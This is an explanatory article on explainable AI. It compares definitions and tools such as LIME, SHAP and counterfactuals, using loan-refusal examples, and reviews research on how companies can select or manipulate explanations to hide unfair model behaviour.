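# Explainability in AI: a disputed concept, and how companies can game explanations

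## What explainability means and why the word is still disputed

An AI system is explainable if people can understand its decisions. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make this possible. It arose because modern machine-learning models learn their own rules from data and store them as thousands, sometimes billions, of numbers, which even their developers usually cannot interpret as reasons. Researchers still disagree about what a correct explanation of such a model would be, but several laws already require companies to explain automated decisions.

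When a bank rejects a woman's loan application on the advice of a scoring model and she asks why, three parties have an interest in the answer. The bank is the deployer, meaning the company or public body that uses an AI system to make or support decisions about people. The EU's AI Act defines the word similarly, as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private use (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*). The applicant is the decision subject. An auditor is anyone outside the bank who checks the system, whether a regulator, a court expert, a researcher or a journalist.

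The applicant, the auditor and the bank want different things from an explanation. The applicant wants to know whether to contest the refusal, or what to change before she tries again. The auditor wants to know how the model treats everybody, and especially whether it penalises a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids basing certain decisions. The bank wants to satisfy both, but may also have a scoring formula to protect. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists exposing proprietary details among the risks of giving explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call the reasons for one decision a local explanation and the general pattern a global one, and they suggest that a search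 for bias needs the global kind. A good explanation for the applicant can therefore be nearly useless to the auditor.

### The tools

Most tools in use give post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method explains the decision afterwards without changing the model. Suppose the bank's model gives the applicant a 58% chance of repaying, compared with 74% for a typical applicant, and the bank lends at 70% or above. She owes €12,000, earns €30,000 a year and has held her job for eight months.

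LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a feature attribution method, meaning it gives each input a number for its share in the decision. The software makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation: "Debts, 0.31 towards refusal; short time in job, 0.18 towards refusal; income, 0.06 towards approval." The formula holds only for applications close to hers, and the analyst picks the setting that determines what counts as close. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that nobody has stated what aspect of the explanation this setting should control.

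SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is also a feature attribution method. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together, treating the inputs as the players and the score as the payoff. Suppose the model has two inputs, her debts and her time in the job. It returns 74% when the software fills in default values for both, 62% with only her real debts, 68% with only her real time in the job, and 58% with both real values. Her debts lower the score by 12 points if they enter the calculation first and by 10 if they enter second, so SHAP assigns them the average, 11. Her time in the job lowers it by 6 or 4, for an average of 5. The shares add up to the 16 points between her score and the typical one, and the output reads: "Your debts lowered your score by 11 points and your short time in the job by 5." LIME and SHAP can give different explanations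 of the same decision, partly because different methods often explain slightly different things, as Biecek and Samek (2024) point out in *Position*.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change: "With debts of €7,000 instead of €12,000, you would have got the loan." The software looks for altered versions of her application that cross the 70% line, preferably those closest to the original. Usually there are many, and somebody has to decide which one she sees. Phillips and colleagues note that a counterfactual need not reveal the inner workings of the model, so a company can keep its formula secret. A counterfactual can also be correct but of no help to her, for instance that she would have got the loan at a different age.

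A surrogate model is a simple model that someone builds to imitate a complex one and shows in its place. The analyst runs the bank's model on many applications, records the decisions, and trains a short rule to reproduce them, such as "Refuse if debts exceed a third of yearly income and the job is under a year old; otherwise approve." Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it explains. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what caused the decision, and high fidelity does not guarantee it. If people in certain postcodes also carry more debt, a rule about debts can match most of the decisions of a model that actually uses postcodes.

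Inherently interpretable models are simple enough to read directly, so they need no simpler imitation to explain them. A typical example is a points table: "Payment history 30 points, debts 12, time in job 4; total 46, pass mark 50." That is the actual computation, and some researchers want high-stakes decisions to use only models of this kind. However, it is disputed which models are simple enough. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and Biecek and Samek think that as few as ten parameters make a model hard to analyse. Even a short formula can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or weak immunity.

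### An old demand and a newer technique

For about half a century, people have asked computers to explain their conclusions. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. GUIDON added teaching rules to MYCIN's medical ones so that students could follow the strategy behind a diagnosis. In the 1980s, truth maintenance systems recorded each inference and could print the chain from a conclusion back to its assumptions. These explanations were comparatively easy to produce because people had written the rules and the program only had to show which ones it had used.

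Even then, a system's explanation did not always describe how it computed its answer. SOPHIE, an electronics tutoring system from the same period, explained faults in qualitative terms that a student could follow, but it ultimately relied on a circuit simulator for its answers.

They diverged much further once models learned their rules from data. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained neural networks. In the 2010s public worry about racial and other bias in criminal sentencing and credit scoring drew wider attention to the subject. That decade, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded an explainable AI programme that aimed to produce "glass box" models that a human operator could follow, without a great loss of performance. LIME appeared in 2016, SHAP in 2017, and an influential paper on counterfactual explanations in 2018. Doshi-Velez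 and Kim reported in 2017 that Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in machine learning from the previous five years.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still describes the field as "a recent subfield", and defines it as explaining an opaque model with a second, approximate model or a measure of variable importance. In that narrow sense the field is recent, or at least its popularity is, but the demand for reasons is old, and so is the idea that a program should supply them. Post-hoc methods turned the explanation into a separate product, which a deployer can pick, tune or replace without changing the model that makes the decisions.

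### Definitions that do not agree

In 2016, Lipton examined what researchers meant by interpretability and found that they used the word for several different ideas. Some meant transparency, which he divided into three kinds: a person can step through the whole model in reasonable time (simulatability), each part of the model has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or the training procedure is well understood. Others meant post-hoc interpretation, which may convey something useful without showing how the model works. Lipton did not choose between these meanings, but asked that anyone who calls a model interpretable first state a specific definition.

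Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", but admitted that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Their more lasting contribution is an account of when explanations are needed. Sorting post by postal code doesn't need them, because the problem is well studied and errors do little harm. Loan approval does, because a bank may want a fair model but be unable to write down everything that fairness requires. They also proposed testing the quality of explanations with real users on real tasks, with ordinary people on simplified tasks, or, where earlier experiments justify it, with a formal proxy such as the number of rules in a model.

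In a report for NIST, Phillips and colleagues set out four principles of explainable AI. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its output (explanation), and the intended audience should understand them (meaningful). They should correctly reflect how the system reached its output (explanation accuracy). The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and with sufficient confidence (knowledge limits). Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the first two principles together do not require the explanation to be true.

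The latest official definition comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose technical specification TS 6254 defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). This definition depends on what counts as a reason. The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March of that year allows two kinds: a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, and a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, "without assumption" about what actually affected the process. The draft counts either one as an explanation if it is put into words that people understand.

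Two imaginary letters from the bank show how much these definitions differ. In the first, the bank clearly tells the applicant that her debts are too high. Debts of that size would be enough for a refusal, but the model gave her a low score because of her postcode. In the second, the bank gives her the model's complete and correct formula, with 400 weights.

| Definition | Clear letter about debts (real cause: postcode) | Complete formula with 400 weights |
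|---|---|---|
| Lipton: simulatability | Fails | Fails |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: understandable terms | Passes | Fails |
| Phillips and colleagues: meaningful | Passes | Fails |
| Phillips and colleagues: explanation accuracy | Fails | Passes |
| ISO/IEC draft: rationale | Fails | Fails for this reader |
| ISO/IEC draft: justification | Passes | Fails for this reader |

One of the experiments Doshi-Velez and Kim propose could expose the problem with the first letter. People see an explanation and a new input, then predict the model's output. Those who had learned from the letter that debts determine the decision would start to guess wrong. But the test requires many applications and someone with access to the model, so an applicant with only one letter couldn't run it.

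The confusion extends to the name of the field. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors separate interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants connected interpretability with understanding the model's internals, and most wanted common definitions. *XAI Handbook* (2021) collects published definitions of "explanation" that describe different kinds of things: a simpler approximation of the model, a collection of the features that contributed to a decision, and a measure of how well a human observer can understand the reasons.

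Research since then has not closed the gap. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and 11% as containing any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is large enough to remain even if the model misread many papers. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who reported using 40 distinct methods between them.

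This may matter less than it seems, since deep learning worked long before anyone had a theory of it, and about three quarters of the people in that survey said explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, measurably better predictions, and that explainability has none. Both points seem right, but for different users. A developer who debugs a model with a loosely defined tool soon finds out whether the fix worked, whereas the loan applicant never finds out whether the letter was true.

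### Questioning a model or justifying it

Biecek and Samek think much of the dispute comes from two groups of researchers using the same word for different goals. In what they call RED XAI (research, explore, debug), explanations help a technical audience question a model, and they should be faithful to the model even if they are hard to read. In BLUE XAI (responsible models, legal issues, trust, ethics), explanations justify decisions to the people they affect, such as a bank customer with a credit score, and they should be simple. The colours come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it.

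Lipton retells a medical case that shows the value of questioning a model's predictions. A model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. An explanation that only reassured the doctors would have been more harmful than no explanation.

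Biecek and Samek argue that RED work is the neglected half. Their evidence is a set of recent, highly cited reviews, most of which focus on trust, fairness and lay users. But of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, 56% claim to test faithfulness and only 11% include a user study, which looks much more RED than BLUE. The division between RED and BLUE is more convincing than the claim of neglect, and it also reveals a problem that Biecek and Samek don't dwell on. They place auditing on the RED side, among the tasks of experts who may need the model's parameters and training data, but the deployer often controls that access. If the bank gives the auditor the same letter it sent to the applicant, the auditor is trying to examine the model using a text that somebody wrote to justify it.

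They also reject the idea that a decision has a single "true explanation", since several equally valid explanations may fit it. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that an explanation which claims to reflect a model must be consistent with what the model does. The two positions are compatible because many explanations of a refusal can meet that requirement at once. A deployer can therefore often choose among explanations without saying anything false.

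### What the deployer intended

Explanation gaming means producing or selecting explanations so that a system appears compliant while its real behaviour stays hidden. Researchers call it fairwashing when it makes an unfair model appear fair. The temptation arises in what the literature calls an adversarial context, where the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposed interests, such as a bank and an applicant who might sue it. Lipton warned in 2016 that someone might "deliberately or not" optimise an algorithm to give misleading but plausible explanations. He pointed to university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination by race or gender. The phrase "deliberately or not" covers at least three situations, which require different proof.

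Deliberate manipulation means building or altering an explanation to hide what the model does. Phillips and colleagues describe a laboratory example in which a model behaves one way on real applications and another way on the artificial ones that a tool like LIME generates. The tool's explanations then describe behaviour that no applicant encounters. Nobody writes such code by accident, so the code itself is evidence of intent. Outside the laboratory, a charge of manipulation needs similarly strong evidence, such as the code or internal messages.

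In self-serving selection, the deployer has several technically defensible explanations and shows the one that suits it, without saying anything false. If debts, time in the job and postcode all counted against the applicant, a letter that mentions only debts is accurate but incomplete. Every explanation leaves something out, so a single letter proves little. Showing that the selection was self-serving requires evidence of the other explanations the bank could have given and of a pattern in its choices. Deployers have a clear motive to select this way. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) cites user studies in which merely adding explanations raised people's trust in automated decisions and their sense that the decisions were fair.

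Some explanations mislead even though there is no evidence that anyone intended them to. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) calls harmful effects of explanations that nobody intended or foresaw "pitfalls", and distinguishes them from "dark patterns", which are designs meant to trick users. The practitioner survey suggests that pitfalls are common. Just over half of the respondents had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and nearly a quarter had either not checked whether it was faithful or had assumed that it was. These habits can produce misleading explanations without any intent to deceive. However, the sample is small and fewer than one in ten respondents named regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey is weak evidence about the people who draft refusal letters.

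"No intent shown" means only that the available evidence doesn't show intent, and that assessment can change. Ehsan and Riedl point out that a pitfall becomes a dark pattern once somebody sets it on purpose. A bank can cross that line without changing its letter. If its own tests reveal that applicants misread the letter, and it keeps sending it because the misreading is convenient, wording that began as a mistake is now deliberate.

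## One income prediction that four methods explain differently

Even for a single prediction, a deployer can choose among defensible explanations. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Adult-Income, a standard dataset from the 1994 US census. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from 12 inputs, including age, occupation, sex and capital gain. It is a gradient-boosted tree, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Its predictions were correct for about 87% of the people in the test data.

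The researchers then used four algorithms to explain the model's prediction for one person. Two were versions of SHAP. One is specific to tree models, and the other, interventional SHAP, replaces inputs with values from a reference dataset. The remaining two were LIME and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals and can score each input by how often it changes in them. The four algorithms ranked the inputs differently. For example, the tree version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE put capital gain first. Bordt and colleagues show the same comparison for the first six people in the test data, so they did not search thousands of cases for an unusual result.

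Biecek and Samek object that the methods measure different quantities. Bordt and colleagues agree, and say that this is their point. A deployer who has to give "the reasons" can choose which quantity to report, and the recipient sees only that one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) likewise say that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because every method rests on assumptions, for example about what it means for an input to be absent.

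The researchers weren't trying to mislead anyone, and they used the settings recommended in each program's documentation where there were any. The experiment is therefore evidence that companies could game explanations, but not that any company has done so.

### A refusal with two sufficient reasons

The methods can disagree even when a model has only two inputs. Suppose a bank refuses credit to anyone with high debts or a low income, and an applicant has both. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0.

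The simplest method removes one factor at a time and checks whether the decision changes. Her low income and her high debts are each enough for the bank to refuse her, so removing only one doesn't change the decision, and the method gives both a weight of 0.

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, average each factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors can enter the calculation. Suppose the reference person has neither problem, so the bank would approve them. The factor that enters first, whether the applicant's debts or her income, raises the result from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1/2. If the reference person instead has low debts but also a low income, the bank would refuse them too. The calculation then starts at 1, neither factor changes it, and both get 0.

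| Method | High debts | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, reference person with neither problem | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values, reference person with low income | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Must change | Must change |

All four rows are correct, but an applicant who reads that her debts and her income both had zero weight would probably look for the cause elsewhere.

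The low-income reference also shows how a deployer could exploit interventional SHAP. The method gives an input no weight if every reference person has the same value for it as the applicant, because swapping two equal values cannot change the score. A bank that compared women only with other women could therefore report that sex contributed nothing, even if its model deducted points for being a woman. The bank could say it was comparing like with like, which would sound sensible.

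Even Shapley values of 1/2 each don't show the applicant whether she has to fix both problems or only one, which is what she most needs to know. Under the original rule she has to fix both. If the bank instead refused only people with high debts *and* low income, she could get the loan by fixing either, but the Shapley values would be the same. Whichever factor entered first would add nothing and the other would add 1, so each would again average 1/2.

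*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between methods to interaction and correlation between inputs. This example has an interaction, because the effect of debts depends on income. Correlation matters because methods differ on whether an input should get credit for another input that moves with it. The paper proposes dividing the data into regions where neither has much influence. In the example, the decision depends only on debts among people with adequate incomes, so every method gives debts full weight there. Among people with low incomes, the bank refuses everyone, so every method gives debts a weight of 0. The methods now agree, but the fact that matters most to this applicant, that a low income is enough for a refusal, appears only in the description of her region and not in the weights.

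### Opposed interests and four choices

Bordt and colleagues argue that the harm from this ambiguity depends on who is explaining to whom. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the same thing, as when developers debug a model or a company builds a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. They can run several methods and keep whatever helps. In an adversarial context, such as a refused loan, the bank has an interest in giving an explanation that the applicant cannot contest. Bordt and colleagues add that people come to trust an expert's reasons over many exchanges, in which bad reasons would eventually be exposed, but a refused applicant may get only one letter.

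They identify four things the deployer controls. The most obvious is the algorithm. They cite a catalogue of 25 existing methods and see no fundamental reason to forbid any of them.

The deployer also sets the algorithm's parameters, such as the number of altered copies that LIME makes and how close they must be to the original. Researchers have proposed sensible defaults for some of these, and simple checks can exclude methods that ignore the model, but many plausible settings remain. A deployer who dislikes LIME's ranking of the inputs may not even need to change a setting, because running LIME again can produce a different ranking. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of sorting ages into bands before training. The banding changed LIME's ranking less than rerunning LIME did, and LIME's results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much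 as SHAP's.

Explanations also depend on the choice of model, which determines the exact shape of the decision boundary, the line between cases the model accepts and cases it rejects. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) whose predictions agreed for 94% of patients. Even when the models agreed about a patient, their SHAP explanations could be quite different. On breast-cancer data, one classifier was 96% accurate and another of the same type, trained on random labels, was 36% accurate. Their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, so a plausible chart is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

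*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) repeated the comparison between models on a much larger scale, with 24 datasets and 93,510 pairings. Even when two models made the same predictions, the rank correlation between their SHAP explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases (1 means the features are in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated). Pairs of tree models mostly agreed, and the disagreement came from pairing different types of model. In one example, a tree model and a linear model both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for the tree model and age for the linear model.

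SHAP may have described both models correctly. Two models can give the same people the same yes or no but compute it differently, and then their explanations should differ. This makes the finding more serious for gaming, because a company can train several equally accurate models, keep the one whose reasons read best, and explain it honestly. Bordt and colleagues note that a code review could in principle catch an explicit attack on an explanation method, but that it is much less clear how an examiner would object to an ordinary choice between two good classifiers.

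The last choice is the reference dataset. Bordt and colleagues built a toy population of two groups and explained the same decision by the same model twice. SHAP assigned nearly all the weight to one input when they compared the person with her own group, and nearly all to the other when they compared her with the whole population. In the debts-or-income example, changing the reference could only shrink both weights together, but here it changes which input gets most of the weight. Nobody has settled which comparison is appropriate in lending.

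### What data scientists did about it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when methods differed on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, or whether an input counted for or against the outcome. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Differences in the numbers themselves did not concern them, since nearly all considered numbers from different methods incomparable.

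The researchers turned these complaints into six measures of agreement and applied them to six explanation methods. One of their datasets came from COMPAS, a tool that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on that data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. But on photographs divided into large patches, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

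They also showed conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions to 25 people, about half of them from universities, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP most often. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how new it was, and another third were that one explanation fit their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky for anyone looking for bias, because a model's bias may itself look unlikely.

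The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution at all, is based on only the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar. These responses show that the problem was real in 2022, but there are too few to estimate how common each habit was.

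Later work has tried to reduce the disagreement or learn from it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, which lets the developer control the amount of disagreement. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique. On a German credit dataset, for instance, several methods gave similar results for the influence of a loan's size and duration.

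Each idea is reasonable for a developer, but together they cause a problem in an audit, because if a bank can train its model to make the methods agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. Sarpong and Commey's remedy is a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. The checklist would at least show the auditor which reference data the bank used, although the bank would still choose that data.

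### When an explanation is informative

Even if the applicant could be sure that the bank had calculated her explanation honestly, she might be unable to conclude anything from it about the model's other decisions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) revises a 2025 result that makes this precise.

The applicant begins with some background knowledge, which the researchers represent as the set of all models that the bank might be using. Her own decision rules out every model that would have given her a different output. Her explanation may rule out more. To see whether that matters, draw a random sample S of other people. Let P(S) be all the combinations of outputs that the models compatible with her decision could give these people, and E(S) the combinations that remain possible once she also has the explanation. The explanation is informative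 if, for a large enough sample,

Pr[E(S) ⊊ P(S)] > 0,

meaning that there is some chance of the explanation excluding at least one combination. This is a low bar. An explanation that merely repeats the applicant's score is perfectly faithful and fails it.

The debts-or-income example passes the test. If the applicant knows that the bank looks only at whether her debts are high and whether her income is low, there are 16 possible rules, and the bank's refusal rules out eight of them. Shapley values of 1/2 each, measured against a person with neither problem, leave only the "or" rule and the "and" rule. Values of 0 and 0, measured against the low-income reference person, leave four of the eight.

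This narrowing can disappear completely with richer sets of models. Günther and colleagues prove this for four families of methods and find assumptions for each that restore some information.

| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients (how the score reacts to tiny changes; LIME is a relative) | Smooth functions in general | Smooth functions whose slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
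| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchors (rules that usually guarantee the same decision) | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a known maximum depth, or rules without exceptions |
| Counterfactuals | Trees of any depth, if a closer counterfactual may exist | Trees with a known maximum depth, or counterfactuals that are certain to be the closest |

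With SHAP, this happens because the applicant's values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with hers, such as the same income to the cent. A deep enough tree can put each other person in the sample into a box so small that it contains no such case. The tree can then give those people any outputs, and an adjustment elsewhere can keep the average, and therefore her explanation, the same. Collecting letters from more applicants doesn't help, because the same construction works for any finite number of explanations.

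If the applicant knew that no case closer to hers than the counterfactual would have led to approval, she would know the decision for a whole region of cases around her own. But practical software searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest, so she usually can't know this.

These theorems are less damaging for ordinary lending data than they first appear. They assume inputs that vary continuously, so that two people almost never share an exact value. In Adult-Income, thousands of people share the same sex or type of employer, and the SHAP proof does not carry over directly to such inputs. The definition also counts only what the applicant can rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are only probable to future research.

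Real models are finite too, so a bank could state a maximum depth along with the explanation, but this may not help much. The proof for limited trees uses samples large enough to fill every leaf, and a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves. An explanation also counts as "informative" if it excludes something, which could be far too little to help anyone decide whether to sue.

### Simplicity against error

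*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses algorithmic information theory, which measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model, much like a surrogate. If the explanation's shortest program is substantially shorter than the model's, the two functions must give different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could not be longer.

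Rao argues from this that regulators face a trilemma, because they cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people understand and negligible error all at once. Rao suggests that some legal requirements may therefore be impossible to meet, such as Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output.

The mathematics does not support a claim that strong. The explanation and the model might differ on only one input in a billion. Rao argues that the error is still non-negligible because its lower bound, the smallest possible difference between two outputs, becomes large enough for sufficiently complex models. But this bound does not depend on the model's complexity. It is zero for a score that can take any value, and for a yes-or-no decision it describes only the worst case, so one wrong answer among millions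 counts as a total failure. The proof does not rule out a short explanation that matches a complex lending model 99.9% of the time.

The legal half of the claim is also doubtful. Bordt and colleagues found that the 2021 draft of the AI Act required transparency to a "certain degree", which the system's documentation and instructions would help to provide. Under official guidance on the EU's data protection law, companies should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, but don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Neither text requires a simple, error-free copy of the whole model. Rao would be right about a law that required one for any model, however complex, but even then the bank could comply by switching to a points table. Bordt and colleagues likewise conclude that a strong duty to explain would rule out black-box models in high-risk uses,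 and that inherently interpretable models would have to replace them.

A refusal letter explains one decision, not the whole model. Rao argues that such local explanations can be far simpler than global ones. The argument is secure when the explanation covers only inputs so similar to the applicant's that the score barely changes, but the explanation is then just a constant equal to the applicant's own score. Günther and colleagues give this accurate, simple constant as an example of a useless explanation.

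### Where the interests are aligned

Bordt and colleagues still consider post-hoc explanations useful for debugging and exploring data, where a wrong lead does little harm, and so do Günther and colleagues. If one method ranks age first and another ranks capital gain first, a developer can vary both inputs or retrain the model without one of them. The disagreement may itself be a clue that the two inputs interact. A refused applicant can't do any of this, and an auditor with access to the model can test its decisions directly.

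This reply is convincing, but the theorems of Günther and colleagues apply equally to honest deployers, whose explanations can still lack information. A doctor who uses a SHAP chart to predict what would happen if a patient's blood pressure fell can therefore be wrong even when the manufacturer has done its best.

Many relationships are also only partly cooperative. Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative only "to a degree", and a manufacturer that works closely with doctors still has a product to sell. Even a bank and a refused applicant share some interests. The bank earns money if she pays down her debts and returns as a good customer, so it has reason to tell her accurately how to do that. Their interests conflict when the real reason for the refusal is one she could sue over.

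## Choosing which true explanation of a refusal to show

Suppose the refused applicant, whose score of 58% was 12 points too low, had asked to borrow €20,000. Suppose also that each extra €1,000 of yearly income adds 1.5 points to her score, each €1,000 off the loan adds 2, and an address across the river adds 12. The bank can send her any of three letters without saying anything false.

| Change that would have got her the loan | New score | What she can do | What she can contest |
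|---|---|---|---|
| Income of €38,000 instead of €30,000 | 58 + 8 × 1.5 = 70% | Seek a raise of more than a quarter | The income figure, if it is wrong |
| Loan of €14,000 instead of €20,000 | 58 + 6 × 2 = 70% | Apply again at once, if €14,000 is enough | Almost nothing |
| Address across the river | 58 + 12 = 70% | Move house | The use of postcodes, especially if they track ethnic origin |

The postcode letter is nearly useless as advice, but it is the only one that shows her that somebody with the same finances across the river would have got the loan. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, distinguish recourse from justification. An explanation meant for recourse should help her get a different decision, so it should name whatever is easiest to change. Justification requires showing her what counted against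 her, and the factors she most needs to see may be ones she cannot change. They warn that counterfactuals, which are chosen because the changes are easy, might conceal that a decision depended largely on race.

A true letter can also be bad advice. If she finds a new job that pays €38,000, her eight months in the old one no longer count. At half a point per month she loses 4 points, and the bank refuses her again at 66%. The letter about income didn't mention that her time in the job had to stay the same. Barocas and colleagues add that lenders set interest rates and can choose which rate the advice leads to. If the bank charges 11% interest at a score of 70% and 6% at 80%, following the letter about a €14,000 loan gets her the 11% rate. To get the 6% rate, she would have to ask for only €9,000.

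### How easily a factor drops out

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which popularised counterfactual explanations, describes the ideal counterfactual as one that makes the smallest possible change, though it adds that several diverse ones are often more informative. Comparing the sizes of changes to income, time in a job and postcode requires a common scale. Software usually takes this scale from the spread of values in the training data, so one lender may treat a year in a job as equal to $5,000 of income and another as equal to $10,000.

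Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how much freedom a company has to choose among explanations in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*. They ran ten counterfactual methods, along with SHAP and a rule-based method, on 40 datasets and two types of model, producing 192,000 explanations. For one 26-year-old widow in the Adult-Income data, two methods changed only her capital gains, to $8,614. Another changed her profile to that of a 39-year-old, never-married man with a master's degree and the relationship status "wife".

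By choosing among the ten counterfactual methods, a provider could on average keep any one of 99.6% of the inputs out of an explanation, and get any one of 62 to 63% of them into one. The first figure is high partly because an input counts as avoidable if just one method leaves it out, and most counterfactuals include only a few inputs. It also covers inputs one at a time, whereas a bank that wants to hide the role of sex may have to hide marital status too. Still, the result shows that a provider rarely needs to tamper with anything to keep a single awkward input out of an explanation.

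An even simpler way is to limit which inputs an explanation can mention. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) points out that DiCE, the counterfactual program from the Adult-Income experiment, accepts a list of the inputs it may change. If the bank takes sex off the list, no explanation will mention it. The paper also describes a scheme that works even if the model doesn't discriminate. The bank could tell refused applicants it favors that they needed to borrow €6,000 less, and tell the others that they needed to earn €8,000 more. Every letter would be true, and an auditor who tested only the model would find nothing wrong. The paper presents both schemes as scenarios and doesn't report a bank that has used either.

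### A formal definition of cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, start from what they call the explanation specification. This is the complete procedure for producing an explanation: the models and data, the explanation methods, and the criterion for ranking the results. For an applicant x, the candidates are

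E(x) = {A_f(x) : f ∈ F, A ∈ M},

where F is the set of models, M is the set of methods, and A_f(x) is the explanation that method A gives for model f. If a method involves chance, each random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) counts as a separate method. A utility function u(x, e) scores each candidate e, for instance by how few inputs it changes, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if a better candidate exists, or formally if

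rank_x(e) > 1.

This compares the bank's choice with its own rule. Intent doesn't matter, so a programming error that returns the second-best candidate also counts as cherry-picking. A bank whose specification excludes postcodes from the start is not cherry-picking, however much it hides. Hinns and colleagues assume the specification is sound and don't assess whether it is fair. In the example with three letters, a rule of "fewest changes" wouldn't determine which letter to show, because each changes one thing, so the tie-breaker would decide. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign of a poor specification.

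A bank can also change the rule after seeing the candidates. In one of their examples, a woman of 30 earns €25,000 in a temporary job, and the bank has five counterfactuals for her. The one with the fewest changes would have her earn €28,000 and be a man. The bank would rather tell her to earn €26,000, get a permanent job and be a year older, which takes three changes instead of two. So it announces that it minimises total distance, after rescaling the inputs so that a change of gender or contract counts as 1, an extra €1,000 as 0.1 and an extra year as 0.2. The distances are

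√(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044 and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025,

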